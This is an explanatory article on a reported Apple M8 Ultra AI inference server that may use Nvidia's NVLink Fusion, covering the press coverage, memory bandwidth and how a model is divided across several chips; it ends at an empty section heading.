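# Apple's reported plan for an M8 Ultra AI server using Nvidia's NVLink

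## What was reported, and the terms needed to follow it

The M8 Ultra server is a computer for running artificial-intelligence (AI) models. Apple has reportedly been developing it for sale to businesses, AI developers and governments. It would contain two or four of Apple's planned M8 Ultra processors. Apple has discussed connecting them with NVLink Fusion, a programme through which Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, supplies its fast chip-to-chip links for use with other companies' processors. The server would not go on sale before 2029, and Apple may still cancel it or build it without Nvidia. All public knowledge of the plan comes from one article, The Information's *Apple Considers Return to Server Market*, published on 16 September 2026.

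### The report and its reservations

The Information is a subscription news site covering the technology industry, and most of the article is behind its paywall. The headline and a short summary are free to read, and both are worded cautiously. Apple "considers" a return to the server market and "has talked with" Nvidia, and the server "could incorporate" Nvidia's networking equipment. The summary is more definite that Apple has been developing the server with plans to sell it to AI developers, among others.

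The remaining details come from other outlets' retellings. In one of the fuller accounts, Rooprai and Sriram, writing for Reuters, attribute the story to The Information's unnamed "people familiar with the matter". According to those people, Apple could offer the server with either two or four M8 Ultra chips, and it is not expected to reach the market until 2029. The project began about a year before the article, with the backing of John Ternus, then Apple's hardware chief and now its chief executive. According to another Reuters version, the server is for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers, and Apple intends it for AI developers, businesses and governments.

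Both Reuters versions say that Apple has considered NVLink Fusion but could still cancel the server or launch it without any Nvidia technology. Rooprai and Sriram add that some Apple staff believe Nvidia has the best available way of connecting the chips. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither Apple nor Nvidia immediately replied to its requests for comment. TechRadar's *Apple weighs its first server since the Xserve* calls the machine "as-yet-unapproved" and says that neither the server nor any arrangement with Nvidia was final.

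The evidence for the server is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for Nvidia's part in it. If The Information's sources are right, Apple has worked on the server for about a year, and the server's first senior backer now runs the company. The sources describe only discussions about NVLink and a preference for it among some staff. Coverage by other outlets adds little evidence for either, since they were repeating The Information and had no sources of their own inside the project.

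### Where the retellings go further

Several headlines presented the discussions as a deal. Asianet Newsable's *Apple Reportedly Taps Nvidia For M8 Ultra AI Servers* suggests by "taps" that Apple has chosen Nvidia, but the article says only that Apple has considered NVLink Fusion and might go ahead without it. Tom's Hardware's *Apple eyes Nvidia NVLink to power its new custom M8 Ultra AI* has a longer headline in which the two companies "reportedly team up for 2029 data center push", but the article explains that the use of NVLink Fusion is not formalised and that neither company has confirmed it. TradingPedia's *Apple Eyes Custom M8 AI Servers via NVLink Tie-Up* (2026) and The News International's *Apple plans AI servers with M8 ultra chips and Nvidia technology* (2026) overstate the matter in the same way.

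The reports also differ on what the 2029 date means. In the Reuters versions, it is the earliest the server might appear. TradingPedia calls the date an "internal goal", and The News International says Apple is "targeting" a launch that year. A goal or target would mean that Apple had a schedule to keep, whereas the Reuters wording leaves room for a launch in 2030 or later.

Other outlets described the talks more firmly than The Information's headline, which puts them in the past without indicating whether they continue. The News International says Apple is "currently in talks", and *Apple plant KI-Server mit M8-Ultra-Chips und prüft NVIDIA-Technologie* (2026), on the Swiss financial site finanzen.ch, uses the German verb for negotiating.

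Reports disagree about which chips NVLink would connect in the server. Patrizio (2026), in *If Apple returns to enterprise server game (with help from Nvidia)*, writes that NVLink Fusion would let Apple connect M8 processors to Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the world's AI arithmetic. The Reuters versions describe a link among the M8 chips themselves, and Tom's Hardware likewise interprets the plan as a server with Apple's processors and no Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia's programme can support either arrangement, which may have caused the confusion. Reuters is the better guide here because its wording is closer to the original report and several other retellings agree with it.

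The retellings also disagree slightly about why Apple would want outside help. Asianet Newsable reports that The Information's sources consider Apple's own connection technology too slow and expensive for larger deployments. TechSpot's *Apple could return to the server market with M8 Ultra hardware* (2026) makes the milder claim that Apple's existing methods could become too slow or too expensive at the scale needed for a server, which Apple has not yet built.

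Apple would sell this machine to companies that want to run AI models on their own equipment, according to *Apple May Return to Server Market With Nvidia Technology* (Charlton, 2026). Apple has not sold a dedicated server since it discontinued the Xserve in 2011. It builds servers for Private Cloud Compute, which handles its users' more demanding AI requests. But according to TechSpot, it has never offered those servers to outside customers and has turned down partners who asked to use them.

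The two efforts are easy to confuse because 2029 appears in reports about both. In July 2026, Engadget's *Apple is reportedly shopping for AI chip companies* cited a Bloomberg report that a server chip based on the M7 Ultra, meant for Apple's own infrastructure, would not be ready until 2029.

### From October to December 2026

No confirmation or denial from Apple or Nvidia has appeared in press coverage up to early December 2026. On 30 September Patrizio described the project as preliminary, and the finanzen.ch article of 2 October repeated the September details without adding to them. Because the product is at least two years away, the companies' silence is weak evidence for or against the plan.

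The closest later development is an unreleased Mac app called Harbor, whose description the leaker Aaron Perris published in November. International Business Times' *Apple Harbor App Leak* attributes the app to Claris, an Apple subsidiary best known for its FileMaker database. Harbor would turn a Mac into a private inference server and let users connect two or more Macs with Thunderbolt 5 cables to run a model too large for one. If the leak is accurate, Apple is interested in people who want to run AI models on hardware they own, the same broad group the server is meant for. But Harbor uses Macs and cables already on sale, so the leak is not evidence for or against the M8 Ultra server going ahead.

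Nvidia's programme also gained a customer that month. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* describes a plan by the South Korean companies Rebellions and SK Telecom to run Rebellions' AI chips on NVLink, with the first systems due in 2028. The article names several other NVLink Fusion partners, but not Apple. Apple's absence would be expected whether its discussions had ended or were continuing in private.

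### Chips, dies and memory

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its output is good enough. During inference, which comes after training, a computer uses these fixed parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

Both stages consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip built for that work is called an accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known examples. Nvidia uses the term XPU for accelerators that other companies design. Apple's M-series chips are harder to classify because each one combines a general-purpose processor (CPU), a GPU and a Neural Engine (Apple's own circuits for AI) in one package. Tom's Hardware therefore suggests thinking of an M8 Ultra as both a CPU and an accelerator.

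"Chip" can mean a single die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package containing several. Manufacturers can make only so large a die economically, so they often build a big processor from several dies. A die made to be joined to others in one package is called a chiplet. The M5 Ultra, Apple's top processor in 2026, has four dies in one package, according to TechRadar. Apple calls the connection between them UltraFusion. The report's "two or four M8 Ultra chips" are therefore two or four packages. If the M8 Ultra kept the four-die design, the larger server would contain sixteen dies. UltraFusion would join the dies within each package, and Apple would need another link, perhaps NVLink, to join the packages.

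In most servers, the CPU and each accelerator have separate memory, and data must move between them. Apple's chips have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU both use directly. This suits inference because the GPU can read a very large model straight from the shared pool, which holds up to 512 gigabytes on the M5 Ultra. But each package normally has its own pool. Two linked machines with 512 gigabytes each have about a terabyte in total, but each chip can access its own half much faster than the other's.

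### Bandwidth, latency and their units

Bandwidth is the amount of data a memory or link moves per second. It matters greatly for inference because a chip generally has to reread the parameters it uses from memory for each new token. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 27 gigabytes. If a chip reads every parameter for each token, the reading alone takes about 23 milliseconds per token at the M5 Ultra's 1.2 terabytes per second. It takes about 99 milliseconds at 273 gigabytes per second, the bandwidth of the chip in Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer.

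Memory bandwidth alone does not determine how fast a machine runs a model. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* tested a 27-billion-parameter model on an M5 Ultra and on a machine nearly identical to the DGX Spark. The Apple machine had more than four times the memory bandwidth but was only slightly more than twice as fast. Most of the test was prompt processing, which depends more on a chip's arithmetic speed than on its memory bandwidth.

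Latency is the delay before even a small message arrives, regardless of the link's bandwidth. Suppose a link carries 10 gigabytes per second and has a latency of 5 microseconds. A 10-kilobyte message takes only 1 microsecond to transmit, so most of the wait is latency, and doubling the bandwidth would barely help. A 1-gigabyte message takes a tenth of a second to transmit, so the latency is negligible.

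Published bandwidth figures use two different units. Network and cable makers usually count in bits (Gb/s), while memory makers count in bytes (GB/s), and a byte is eight bits. Thunderbolt 5, the fastest wired connection on a Mac, carries 80 gigabits per second, or 10 gigabytes per second.

Bandwidth figures can be hard to compare because most links send and receive at the same time. Some companies publish the rate for one direction, while others, including Nvidia, add the two together. According to Hardwareluxx, a GPU with fifth-generation NVLink has 18 links that each carry 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, which makes 900 gigabytes per second one way and 1.8 terabytes per second in total.

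| Connection | One direction | Both directions added |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderbolt 5, one cable | 10 GB/s | 20 GB/s |
| NVLink, fifth generation, all links of one GPU | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| NVLink, sixth generation, all links of one accelerator | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |

Sixth-generation NVLink has 180 times the bandwidth of Thunderbolt 5 when both directions are counted for each link. TechRadar's figure of about 240 is too high because it divides NVLink's total for both directions, 3.6 terabytes per second, by 15 gigabytes per second, which Thunderbolt 5 can carry in only one direction, using a special mode that slows the other. Even the ratio of 180 compares an accelerator's total NVLink bandwidth with a single Thunderbolt cable, and a Mac Studio has several Thunderbolt ports.

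### Scale-up and scale-out

Engineers distinguish two ways of adding chips to a system. A scale-up link joins accelerators closely enough to work on one problem as if they were a single computer. NVLink is a scale-up link, and it connects 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's current racks. A scale-out network, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, joins separate computers that each do more of the work on their own and exchange data less often. It can span a whole data centre, but with lower bandwidth and higher latency for each chip.

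According to Reuters, NVLink Fusion would connect the M8 chips in Apple's server, which is a scale-up task, and a small one at two or four chips. The complaint that Apple's own links are too slow for larger deployments fits that reading less well. It could refer to joining many servers, which would ordinarily require a scale-out network. Tom's Hardware points out that The Information does not explain the complaint in engineering terms.

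## The M8 Ultra and the chips it would follow

Apple has not announced an M8 Ultra, and no specifications are public. The best stand-in is the M5 Ultra, the processor in the more expensive versions of the Mac Studio desktop, which Apple began delivering on 22 September 2026. Its figures will be about three years old by 2029, and the M8 Ultra's should be higher. The M5 Ultra's figures still show what limits such a chip when it runs a large AI model, and why Apple might want more than one in a server.

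### Four dies that work as one processor

An M5 Ultra consists of two M5 Max chips, each made of two dies. Apple (2026) introduced the two-die design in March under the name Fusion Architecture. Each M5 Max has 18 CPU cores and up to 40 GPU cores. Apple did not specify what each die contains, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple eyes Nvidia NVLink*, one holds the CPU and the other holds the GPU and the Neural Engine. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) adds that the M5 Max and the smaller M5 Pro have identical CPU dies and differ mainly in their GPU dies. Apple can therefore give a chip more graphics and AI power without redesigning its CPU, so an M8 Ultra could have a different balance of CPU and GPU power from the M5 Ultra.

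UltraFusion joins the two M5 Max halves of the M5 Ultra. Apple (2026) said in its August announcement of the chip that the bandwidth between dies is more than 4.4 terabytes per second (TB/s). Its predecessor, the 2025 M3 Ultra, had only two dies, with 2.5 TB/s between them, according to Engadget's *Apple M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra*.

That bandwidth makes unified memory practical on a chip in several pieces. A GPU core in one half often needs data from memory attached to the other half. The M5 Ultra's memory delivers 1.2 TB/s, so if the data were spread evenly, about 0.6 TB/s would have to cross between the halves. Apple does not specify whether its 4.4 TB/s counts one direction or both, but even if it counts both, each direction could carry more than three times that traffic.

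Apple says the four dies therefore behave like "a single unified processor". They appear to software as one GPU with up to 80 cores and one pool of up to 512 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a developer does not have to divide a model between them. Two Ultra chips joined by a Thunderbolt 5 cable would not behave like one larger Ultra, because UltraFusion has at least 220 times the cable's bandwidth.

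The M5 Ultra has twice the memory bandwidth of an M5 Max, as expected from two chips side by side, but four times the maximum capacity (512 GB, compared with 128 GB). Apple presumably achieves this with denser memory parts, which add capacity but not bandwidth.

### How fast one user can get an answer

Because the chip must reread the parameters it uses for every token, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

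**maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

The number of bytes depends on the model's design. Many of the largest models use a "mixture of experts", in which developers divide most of the parameters into groups and the model uses only a few of those groups for any one token. The parameters it uses for a token are called active parameters. The number of bytes also depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. For inference, developers often compress parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

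To run a model with 40 billion active parameters stored at 4 bits each, the chip must read 20 GB from memory for every token. At 1.2 TB/s, it can generate at most 60 tokens per second for one user. The limit falls to 30 at 8 bits per parameter and 15 at 16 bits. Extra GPU cores would not raise these limits, because memory bandwidth sets them.

Actual speeds are lower, partly because memory rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth. The chip must also read the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in the conversation so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer. If the chip had to read 5 GB of cache along with the 20 GB of parameters, the limit in the example would drop from 60 tokens per second to 48.

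Operators can get more tokens from each read by serving several users together. The chip reads a parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token. This raises total output well above 60 tokens per second, although no single user's answer arrives faster. The gain is smaller for a mixture of experts, since different users' tokens often need different groups of parameters. Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a full read, which lowers the formula's bytes read per token and speeds up a single user's answer.

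Prompt processing avoids this limit because the chip can handle many prompt tokens each time it reads the parameters. Apple (2026), in the Mac Studio announcement, claims that the M5 Ultra processes prompts up to four times faster than the M3 Ultra, largely because of new matrix-multiplication circuits in each GPU core. Memory bandwidth rose by only half, which raises the limit in the example from 40 tokens per second to 60. A person who pastes in a long document would wait much less time for the answer to begin, but the answer would then appear only modestly faster.

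When a Mac runs a language model with the usual software, the GPU does nearly all of the work and the Neural Engine contributes almost nothing. HotHardware's *Apple Could Challenge NVIDIA With A Monster M7 Ultra Chip* points out that users can watch the GPU reach full load while the Neural Engine stays at zero. For an inference server, the important parts of an M8 Ultra would be its GPU and memory.

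### Whether the model fits

The number of active parameters determines how much the chip reads for each token, but the memory has to hold every parameter, since the next token could use any of them. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes 500 GB. On a 512 GB chip, that leaves 12 GB for everything else, including the KV cache and the operating system.

Memory makers count a gigabyte as slightly more than a billion bytes, so 512 GB of memory holds about 550 billion bytes. But 4-bit formats also store scaling factors alongside the parameters, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter in one common format and 4.5 in another. At 4.25 bits, the model needs 531 billion bytes and just fits, with little room for long conversations or several users. It does not fit at 4.5 bits, where it needs 563 billion bytes.

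Models of this size are already in use. Nvidia bases some of its published performance projections on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and on another model with two trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger one would take up about a terabyte. Four chips with 512 GB each could hold it in about half their memory, though they would have to exchange partial results for every token.

Capacity on this scale is also expensive. The M5 Ultra Mac Studio starts at $5,499, and Engadget estimated that the 512 GB version, which Apple had scheduled for late October, would cost about $15,000. Dent (2026) judged in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* that the M5 Ultra's extra performance over the M5 Max justified the $11,299 price only for select buyers.

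### Compared with Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia's current data-centre GPU is Rubin. Its first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in a single quarter, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The table compares one Rubin GPU with one M5 Ultra. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Apple M5 Ultra | Nvidia Rubin GPU |
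|---|---|---|
| Memory type | Not stated; probably LPDDR5X | HBM4 |
| Maximum capacity | 512 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 427 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |
| Speed limit at 20 GB per token | 60 tokens per second | 960 tokens per second |

Older descriptions of Rubin give a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that Nvidia lowered the figure in September without announcing it. The same revision cut Rubin's NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 TB/s, the usual figure for sixth-generation NVLink, to 3 TB/s. The new figure is 150 times the bandwidth of a Thunderbolt 5 cable, down from 180 times.

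Most of the difference comes from the type of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor, with many connections to it. The HBM4 standard gives each stack 2,048 data connections and about 2 TB/s of bandwidth. A single stack is therefore faster than the M5 Ultra's entire memory, and a GPU like Rubin usually has eight stacks.

Apple calls the M5 Ultra's memory "high-bandwidth" but does not claim to use HBM. The memory appears to be LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and laptops. At 9.6 gigabits per second on each of 1,024 connections, LPDDR5X would deliver 1.23 TB/s, which matches Apple's figure. If so, each connection on the M5 Ultra is about as fast as one on Rubin, and Rubin has higher bandwidth because it has sixteen times as many connections. But using HBM limits Rubin's memory capacity, because HBM is expensive and there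 is room for only a certain number of stacks around a processor.

Jon Peddie Research likewise says that capacity helps a system keep a large model, long conversations and many users in memory, while bandwidth helps it generate tokens. The M5 Ultra has more memory than Rubin but takes far longer to read it. A model that filled all 512 GB and used every parameter for each token could produce only about two tokens per second. The M5 Ultra is much better suited to mixture-of-experts models. A trillion-parameter model with 40 billion active parameters needs the large memory, but the chip reads only 4 per cent of those trillion parameters for each token.

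Sixty tokens per second is fast enough for a person reading an answer, but slow for an AI agent that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts. At the limits in the table, 10,000 tokens would take nearly three minutes on an M5 Ultra and about ten seconds on Rubin. Rubin's bandwidth also matters to a cloud company that wants each expensive GPU to serve many customers at once. Apple's design suits a small group of users who want to run a very large model on few chips and can accept moderate speed.

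Apple gives the M5 Ultra's AI arithmetic speed only as a multiple of its older chips' speed, so it can't be compared directly with the 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations per second) that Nvidia lists for Rubin at low precision. Nvidia also pairs every two Rubin GPUs with a CPU that can have up to 1.5 TB of its own LPDDR5X memory. An Nvidia system can therefore also keep a very large model in slower memory, so Apple's advantage in capacity is smaller against a whole system than against a single GPU.

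### The reported M7 Ultra and M8 family

Most of what is known about Apple's next large chips comes from a Bloomberg report by Mark Gurman in July 2026, which other outlets summarised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple's rumored M7 Ultra targets 1.5TB of memory and Blackwell-class AI performance*, Apple plans to release the basic M7 in the first half of 2027, the M7 Pro and M7 Max at the end of that year, and the M7 Ultra in 2028. An M8 chip code-named Soko and a chip called Cardinal, for high-end Macs, belong to the 2028 generation. Apple has not confirmed any of these plans.

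Gurman reported that Apple was designing the M7 Ultra for up to 1.5 TB of unified memory. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would take up a third of that. The design target does not guarantee a Mac or a server with that much memory. Whether Apple sells one depends on the supply of memory, which has been scarce and expensive in 2026. Notebookcheck relayed Gurman's expectation that the M5 Ultra would support about 768 GB, but a few weeks later Apple announced it with 512 GB. The higher figure may still be correct for the server version of the M5 Ultra, to which TechSpot attributes it. Apple has not published how much memory that version has.

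Gurman also wrote that the M7 Ultra would bring Apple "closer to the class of dedicated AI accelerators" such as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. Several headlines shortened this to "Blackwell-class", which is a stronger claim. The reports don't give the M7 Ultra's memory bandwidth, so nobody can estimate how quickly it would generate tokens. If Apple tripled the memory capacity but left the bandwidth at 1.2 TB/s, the model in the earlier example would still generate at most 60 tokens per second.

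The only technical detail reported about the M8 family is that it would use a 1.4-nanometre manufacturing process. The figure no longer corresponds to the size of any part of a chip, but each new process generally fits more transistors into the same area and reduces the power they use. Apple made the M5 Max on a 3-nanometre process and the M6 on a 2-nanometre one, so the M8 would be two steps beyond the M5 Ultra. That should allow a more powerful GPU but would do little for memory bandwidth, which depends on the type of memory and the number of connections to it.

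Memory bandwidth rose by half between the M3 Ultra and the M5 Ultra. If it rises by half again with the M7 Ultra and once more with the M8 Ultra, the M8 Ultra would have 2.7 TB/s in 2029, about a seventh of what Rubin has now. That would limit it to 135 tokens per second in the example. This is only an extrapolation, and Apple could depart from it by adopting HBM or a wider memory connection.

The reported dates are consistent with a server in 2029. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Apple's chips, plans to begin mass production on its 1.4-nanometre process in the second half of 2028. The M7 Ultra is due roughly a year after the basic M7. If an M8 Ultra followed the basic M8 by a similar interval, it would be ready in late 2029 at the earliest.

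It is less clear how the M8 Ultra server relates to the M7-based server chip in Gurman's report. According to TechSpot, that chip would succeed a server based on the M5 Ultra. Apple's interest in AI server chips is older than either project. Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple is developing specialized chips for glasses, new Macs, and AI servers* that the company was designing them in May 2025, some months before the M8 Ultra project is said to have begun.

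The two reports could describe separate machines, one for Apple's own data centres and one for sale. They name different chips, and the M7-based machine was reportedly for Apple's own use. But both give 2029, and two new server designs in one year would be a lot for a company that has sold no servers since 2011. Apple might have moved a single project from the M7 to the M8 between July and September, or Bloomberg's and The Information's sources might have used different names for the same chip. Because this is unclear, the M7 Ultra's reported 1.5 TB and its comparison with Blackwell may not apply to the M8 Ultra server.

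## Why several chips need a fast link to run one model

A model may need to run on several Ultra chips because it is too large for one chip's memory or because one chip would read it too slowly. According to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, takes up about 493 GB even in a 4-bit format and does not fit on a 512 GB Mac once working memory is included. A second chip provides enough space, but then neither chip can produce a token on its own. The chips have to exchange data, and the amount depends on how the software divides the model between them.

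### Three ways to divide a model

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer revises and passes to the next. The length of this list is the model's hidden size. Each layer consists mainly of an attention block, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which holds most of the parameters.

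Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. If a model has 80 layers and the server has four chips, the first chip runs layers 1 to 20 and sends the hidden state to the second chip, which continues from layer 21. Each token needs only three of these transfers. With a hidden size of 8,192 and 16-bit values, each transfer is 16 kilobytes. But the chips work in turn, so while one works on a user's token, the other three are idle. *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a talk from Apple's 2026 developer conference, explains that this arrangement makes room for a larger model but does not speed up inference. An operator with several users can keep all the chips busy by starting one user's token while later chips process another's, which raises total output but not the speed of any one answer.

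Tensor parallelism divides every layer among all the chips, and they all work on the same token at once. Four chips can then read the model four times as fast as one, because each reads only its own quarter. The drawback is that no chip has a complete result. Suppose a block has to calculate y = Wx, where x is a list of inputs and W is a table of parameters. The software cuts both into four matching parts:

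**y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + W₄x₄**

Each chip calculates one of the four terms. Every term is as long as y, but its entries are only partial sums. If the four chips get 3, 5, −2 and 1 for the first entry, the correct value is 7, and all four need that value before they can start the next block. An exchange called an all-reduce adds the partial sums and gives every chip the total. Usually there is one all-reduce after each attention block and another after each feed-forward block, so an 80-layer model needs 160 for every token it generates.

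Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each chip stores some of the experts, which are groups of the model's parameters. When a layer routes a token to an expert on another chip, the software sends the token's hidden state there and gets the result back. If many tokens are in progress, every chip may have to send different data to every other chip, an exchange called an all-to-all. Meta's software for speeding up training and inference on AMD's GPUs includes both all-reduce and all-to-all (Meta, 2026).

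On four chips, a hidden state travels to at most three other chips and back, if each chip first adds up the results from its own experts. The main weakness of expert parallelism is uneven work. If many tokens need experts on the same chip, the other chips have to wait for it, and with only one user, some chips may have nothing to do in a given layer. Expert parallelism therefore suits a busy server better than a personal one.

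### What an all-reduce costs

The simplest way to do an all-reduce would be for every chip to send its whole partial result to every other chip. A ring all-reduce sends less data. For N chips arranged in a circle, it works like this:

1. Each chip cuts its partial result into N equal pieces.
2. Each chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has the complete total for one piece.
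3. The chips pass the finished pieces around the circle. After another N − 1 rounds, every chip has all of them.

A chip sends one piece, or 1/N of the message, in each of the 2(N − 1) rounds. Therefore:

**data sent by each chip = 2(N − 1)/N × message size**

With two chips, each chip sends as much data as the message contains, and with four, each sends 1.5 times as much. The multiple stays below 2 however many chips there are. Adding chips therefore hardly increases the data each one sends, but it adds rounds, and every round has its own delay.

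For example, four chips might use tensor parallelism to run a model with 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and 16-bit values. A user gives the model a prompt of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words of English. The chips process all the tokens at once, so the message in each all-reduce contains 8,192 hidden states of 8,192 values at 2 bytes each, or 134 megabytes (MB). Each chip sends 1.5 times as much, about 201 MB. Over the 160 all-reduces, that adds up to 32 GB per chip.

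| Connection | Rate in one direction | One all-reduce | All 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Thunderbolt 5 link | 10 GB/s | 20 milliseconds | 3.2 seconds |
| NVLink, sixth generation | 1,800 GB/s | 0.11 milliseconds | 18 milliseconds |

These times are for an ideal case in which every link runs at its full rated speed, messages start without delay, the additions take no time, and the chips do no other work during an exchange. At the lower NVLink bandwidth that Nvidia now gives for Rubin, the 18-millisecond time rises to 21 milliseconds.

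The table also compares all of an accelerator's NVLink connections with a single cable. If four Macs were each cabled to the other three, using all the cables at once could reduce the 3.2 seconds to about 1.1. Shrinking the values to 8 bits, as Meta does in its large exchanges, would halve the traffic in this example but lose some precision.

The faster the chips calculate, the more three seconds of communication matters. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion parameters and needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the prompt takes about 1,150 trillion operations. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists the M3 Ultra at 28.3 trillion operations per second. Four M3 Ultras at full speed would need about 10 seconds, so another 3.2 seconds for communication would be tolerable. The M5 Ultra processes prompts up to four times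 faster, by Apple's figures. At that speed, four of them would finish the arithmetic in about 2.5 seconds, which is less time than they would spend exchanging results. An M8 Ultra should be faster still, so it would lose even more of its advantage to a Thunderbolt-speed link.

### Why delay matters more for a single token

Once the model starts writing its answer, it processes one token at a time for each user. Each all-reduce message shrinks to one 16-kilobyte hidden state. In a ring, each chip sends about 25 kilobytes, which takes 2.5 microseconds over Thunderbolt 5. All 160 exchanges take 0.4 milliseconds. A link with 180 times the bandwidth would save almost all of that time, but the user wouldn't notice.

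Latency adds much more time. Huang and colleagues measured a delay of 21.3 microseconds for small messages between two M3 Ultra Macs using RDMA over Thunderbolt, and 210.9 microseconds over the Macs' built-in 10-gigabit Ethernet. An all-reduce around a ring of four chips takes six rounds, each of which incurs that delay. If the chips have direct connections to one another, each can instead send its whole partial result to the other three at once, in a single round. This sends more data than the ring, but the difference hardly matters with such a small message.

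The next table applies those delays to the same 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, or 35 GB. A chip with the M5 Ultra's 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs 29 milliseconds to read the model, and four such chips, each reading a quarter of it, need 7.3 milliseconds. The speeds in the table are upper limits because they account only for reading time and latency.

| Arrangement | Waiting time per token | Maximum tokens per second |
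|---|---|---|
| One chip | None | 34 |
| Four chips, RDMA, one round | 3.4 milliseconds | 93 |
| Four chips, RDMA, six rounds | 20 milliseconds | 36 |
| Four chips, Ethernet, one round | 34 milliseconds | 24 |
| Four chips, Ethernet, six rounds | 202 milliseconds | 5 |
| Four chips, no delay | None | 137 |

With ordinary Ethernet, four chips would be slower than one. Even with RDMA, a ring would lose nearly all of the benefit. Tensor parallelism is worthwhile for a single user only with both low latency and direct connections. A better link could still help by shortening delays, not by raising bandwidth. Cutting each delay to 2 microseconds, for example, would raise the limit from 93 to 131 tokens per second.

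### Which uses need the faster link

Long prompts are one case where bandwidth matters, because every token in the prompt adds to the size of the messages between chips. People send long prompts when they ask questions about long documents, and AI agents do when they repeatedly read large amounts of code.

Serving many users at once also increases the amount of data the chips must exchange. If 32 people are waiting for their next token, each all-reduce has to carry 32 hidden states. Over one Thunderbolt 5 link, the 160 exchanges would then take at least 12.6 milliseconds, which is longer than the 7.3 milliseconds the four chips spend reading the model. With 256 users, the exchanges would take about 100 milliseconds over Thunderbolt and 0.6 milliseconds over sixth-generation NVLink. A server used by a whole office or by paying customers would reach this limit much sooner than a few Macs used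 by one person.

Many other uses need less bandwidth. If a model fits on one chip, an operator can put a copy on each chip and divide the users among them, and the chips exchange no data during inference. One person having short conversations with a very large model needs low latency but would gain little from NVLink's extra bandwidth.

Pipeline parallelism also reduces the need for a faster link. In the example above, it would send the prompt's 134 MB of hidden states across each boundary between chips only once, which takes 13 milliseconds over Thunderbolt. If the software cut the prompt into sections and fed them through one after another, all four chips could work at the same time for most of the job. Slow links could therefore serve an operator who cared mainly about total output fairly well. The faster link is most valuable when each user also wants a quick answer, because with pipeline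 parallelism the generation stage would still run at the speed of one chip.

An even slower connection can be enough if the work is divided differently. The software developer Willison describes a demonstration in which one of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers processed the prompt and an M3 Ultra Mac generated the answer. The Spark is faster at arithmetic, but the Mac has three times the memory bandwidth. The Spark sent its KV cache to the Mac over 10-gigabit Ethernet, starting with the early layers while it was still working on the later ones.

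### How RDMA over Thunderbolt works

Clusters of Macs are the best available evidence of how Apple's chips perform when several run one model together. These clusters became much more practical in late 2025, when Apple introduced RDMA over Thunderbolt in macOS 26.2, a feature that requires Thunderbolt 5.

On an ordinary network connection, data passes through the operating system's networking software at both ends, which takes processor time and adds delay. RDMA avoids most of that. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers first published in March 2026, describes the steps. A program on each Mac first reserves memory that the Thunderbolt hardware may use. The receiving program then posts a request with the address for the incoming data. When the other Mac sends a matching message, the Thunderbolt controller copies the data straight to that address.

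Macs clustered with this feature do not have unified memory like that inside a single chip, although Apple describes the cluster as having "a vast shared memory pool". The feature supports only sending and receiving, and a Mac cannot read or change another Mac's memory unless a program on that other Mac has asked for the data. A GPU therefore can't directly fetch a parameter stored on another Mac.

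The hardware doesn't confirm that data has arrived undamaged either, so a program that requires confirmation has to include its own check. The hardware also limits each message to about 16.8 MB, so the 134 MB exchanges in the example would have to be split into at least nine parts.

Apple provides software that handles these details for most users. JACCL, its open-source communication library, carries out all-reduces and similar exchanges over RDMA. MLX, its open-source machine-learning framework, uses JACCL to run models across several Macs. According to the MLX documentation, JACCL has about a tenth of the latency of the framework's older ring method, which uses ordinary networking, and is necessary for tensor parallelism. The documentation also states that the CPU handles communication and the GPU handles calculation. Each exchange therefore includes a handover between the two, in addition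 to the time on the cable.

MLX uses tensor parallelism by default and offers pipeline parallelism for some models. According to Apple, JACCL uses direct exchanges when latency matters and a ring when bandwidth matters. EXO, a separate open-source program built on MLX, makes a cluster easier to set up. A user connects the Macs, opens EXO on each one and downloads a model.

### What testers measured

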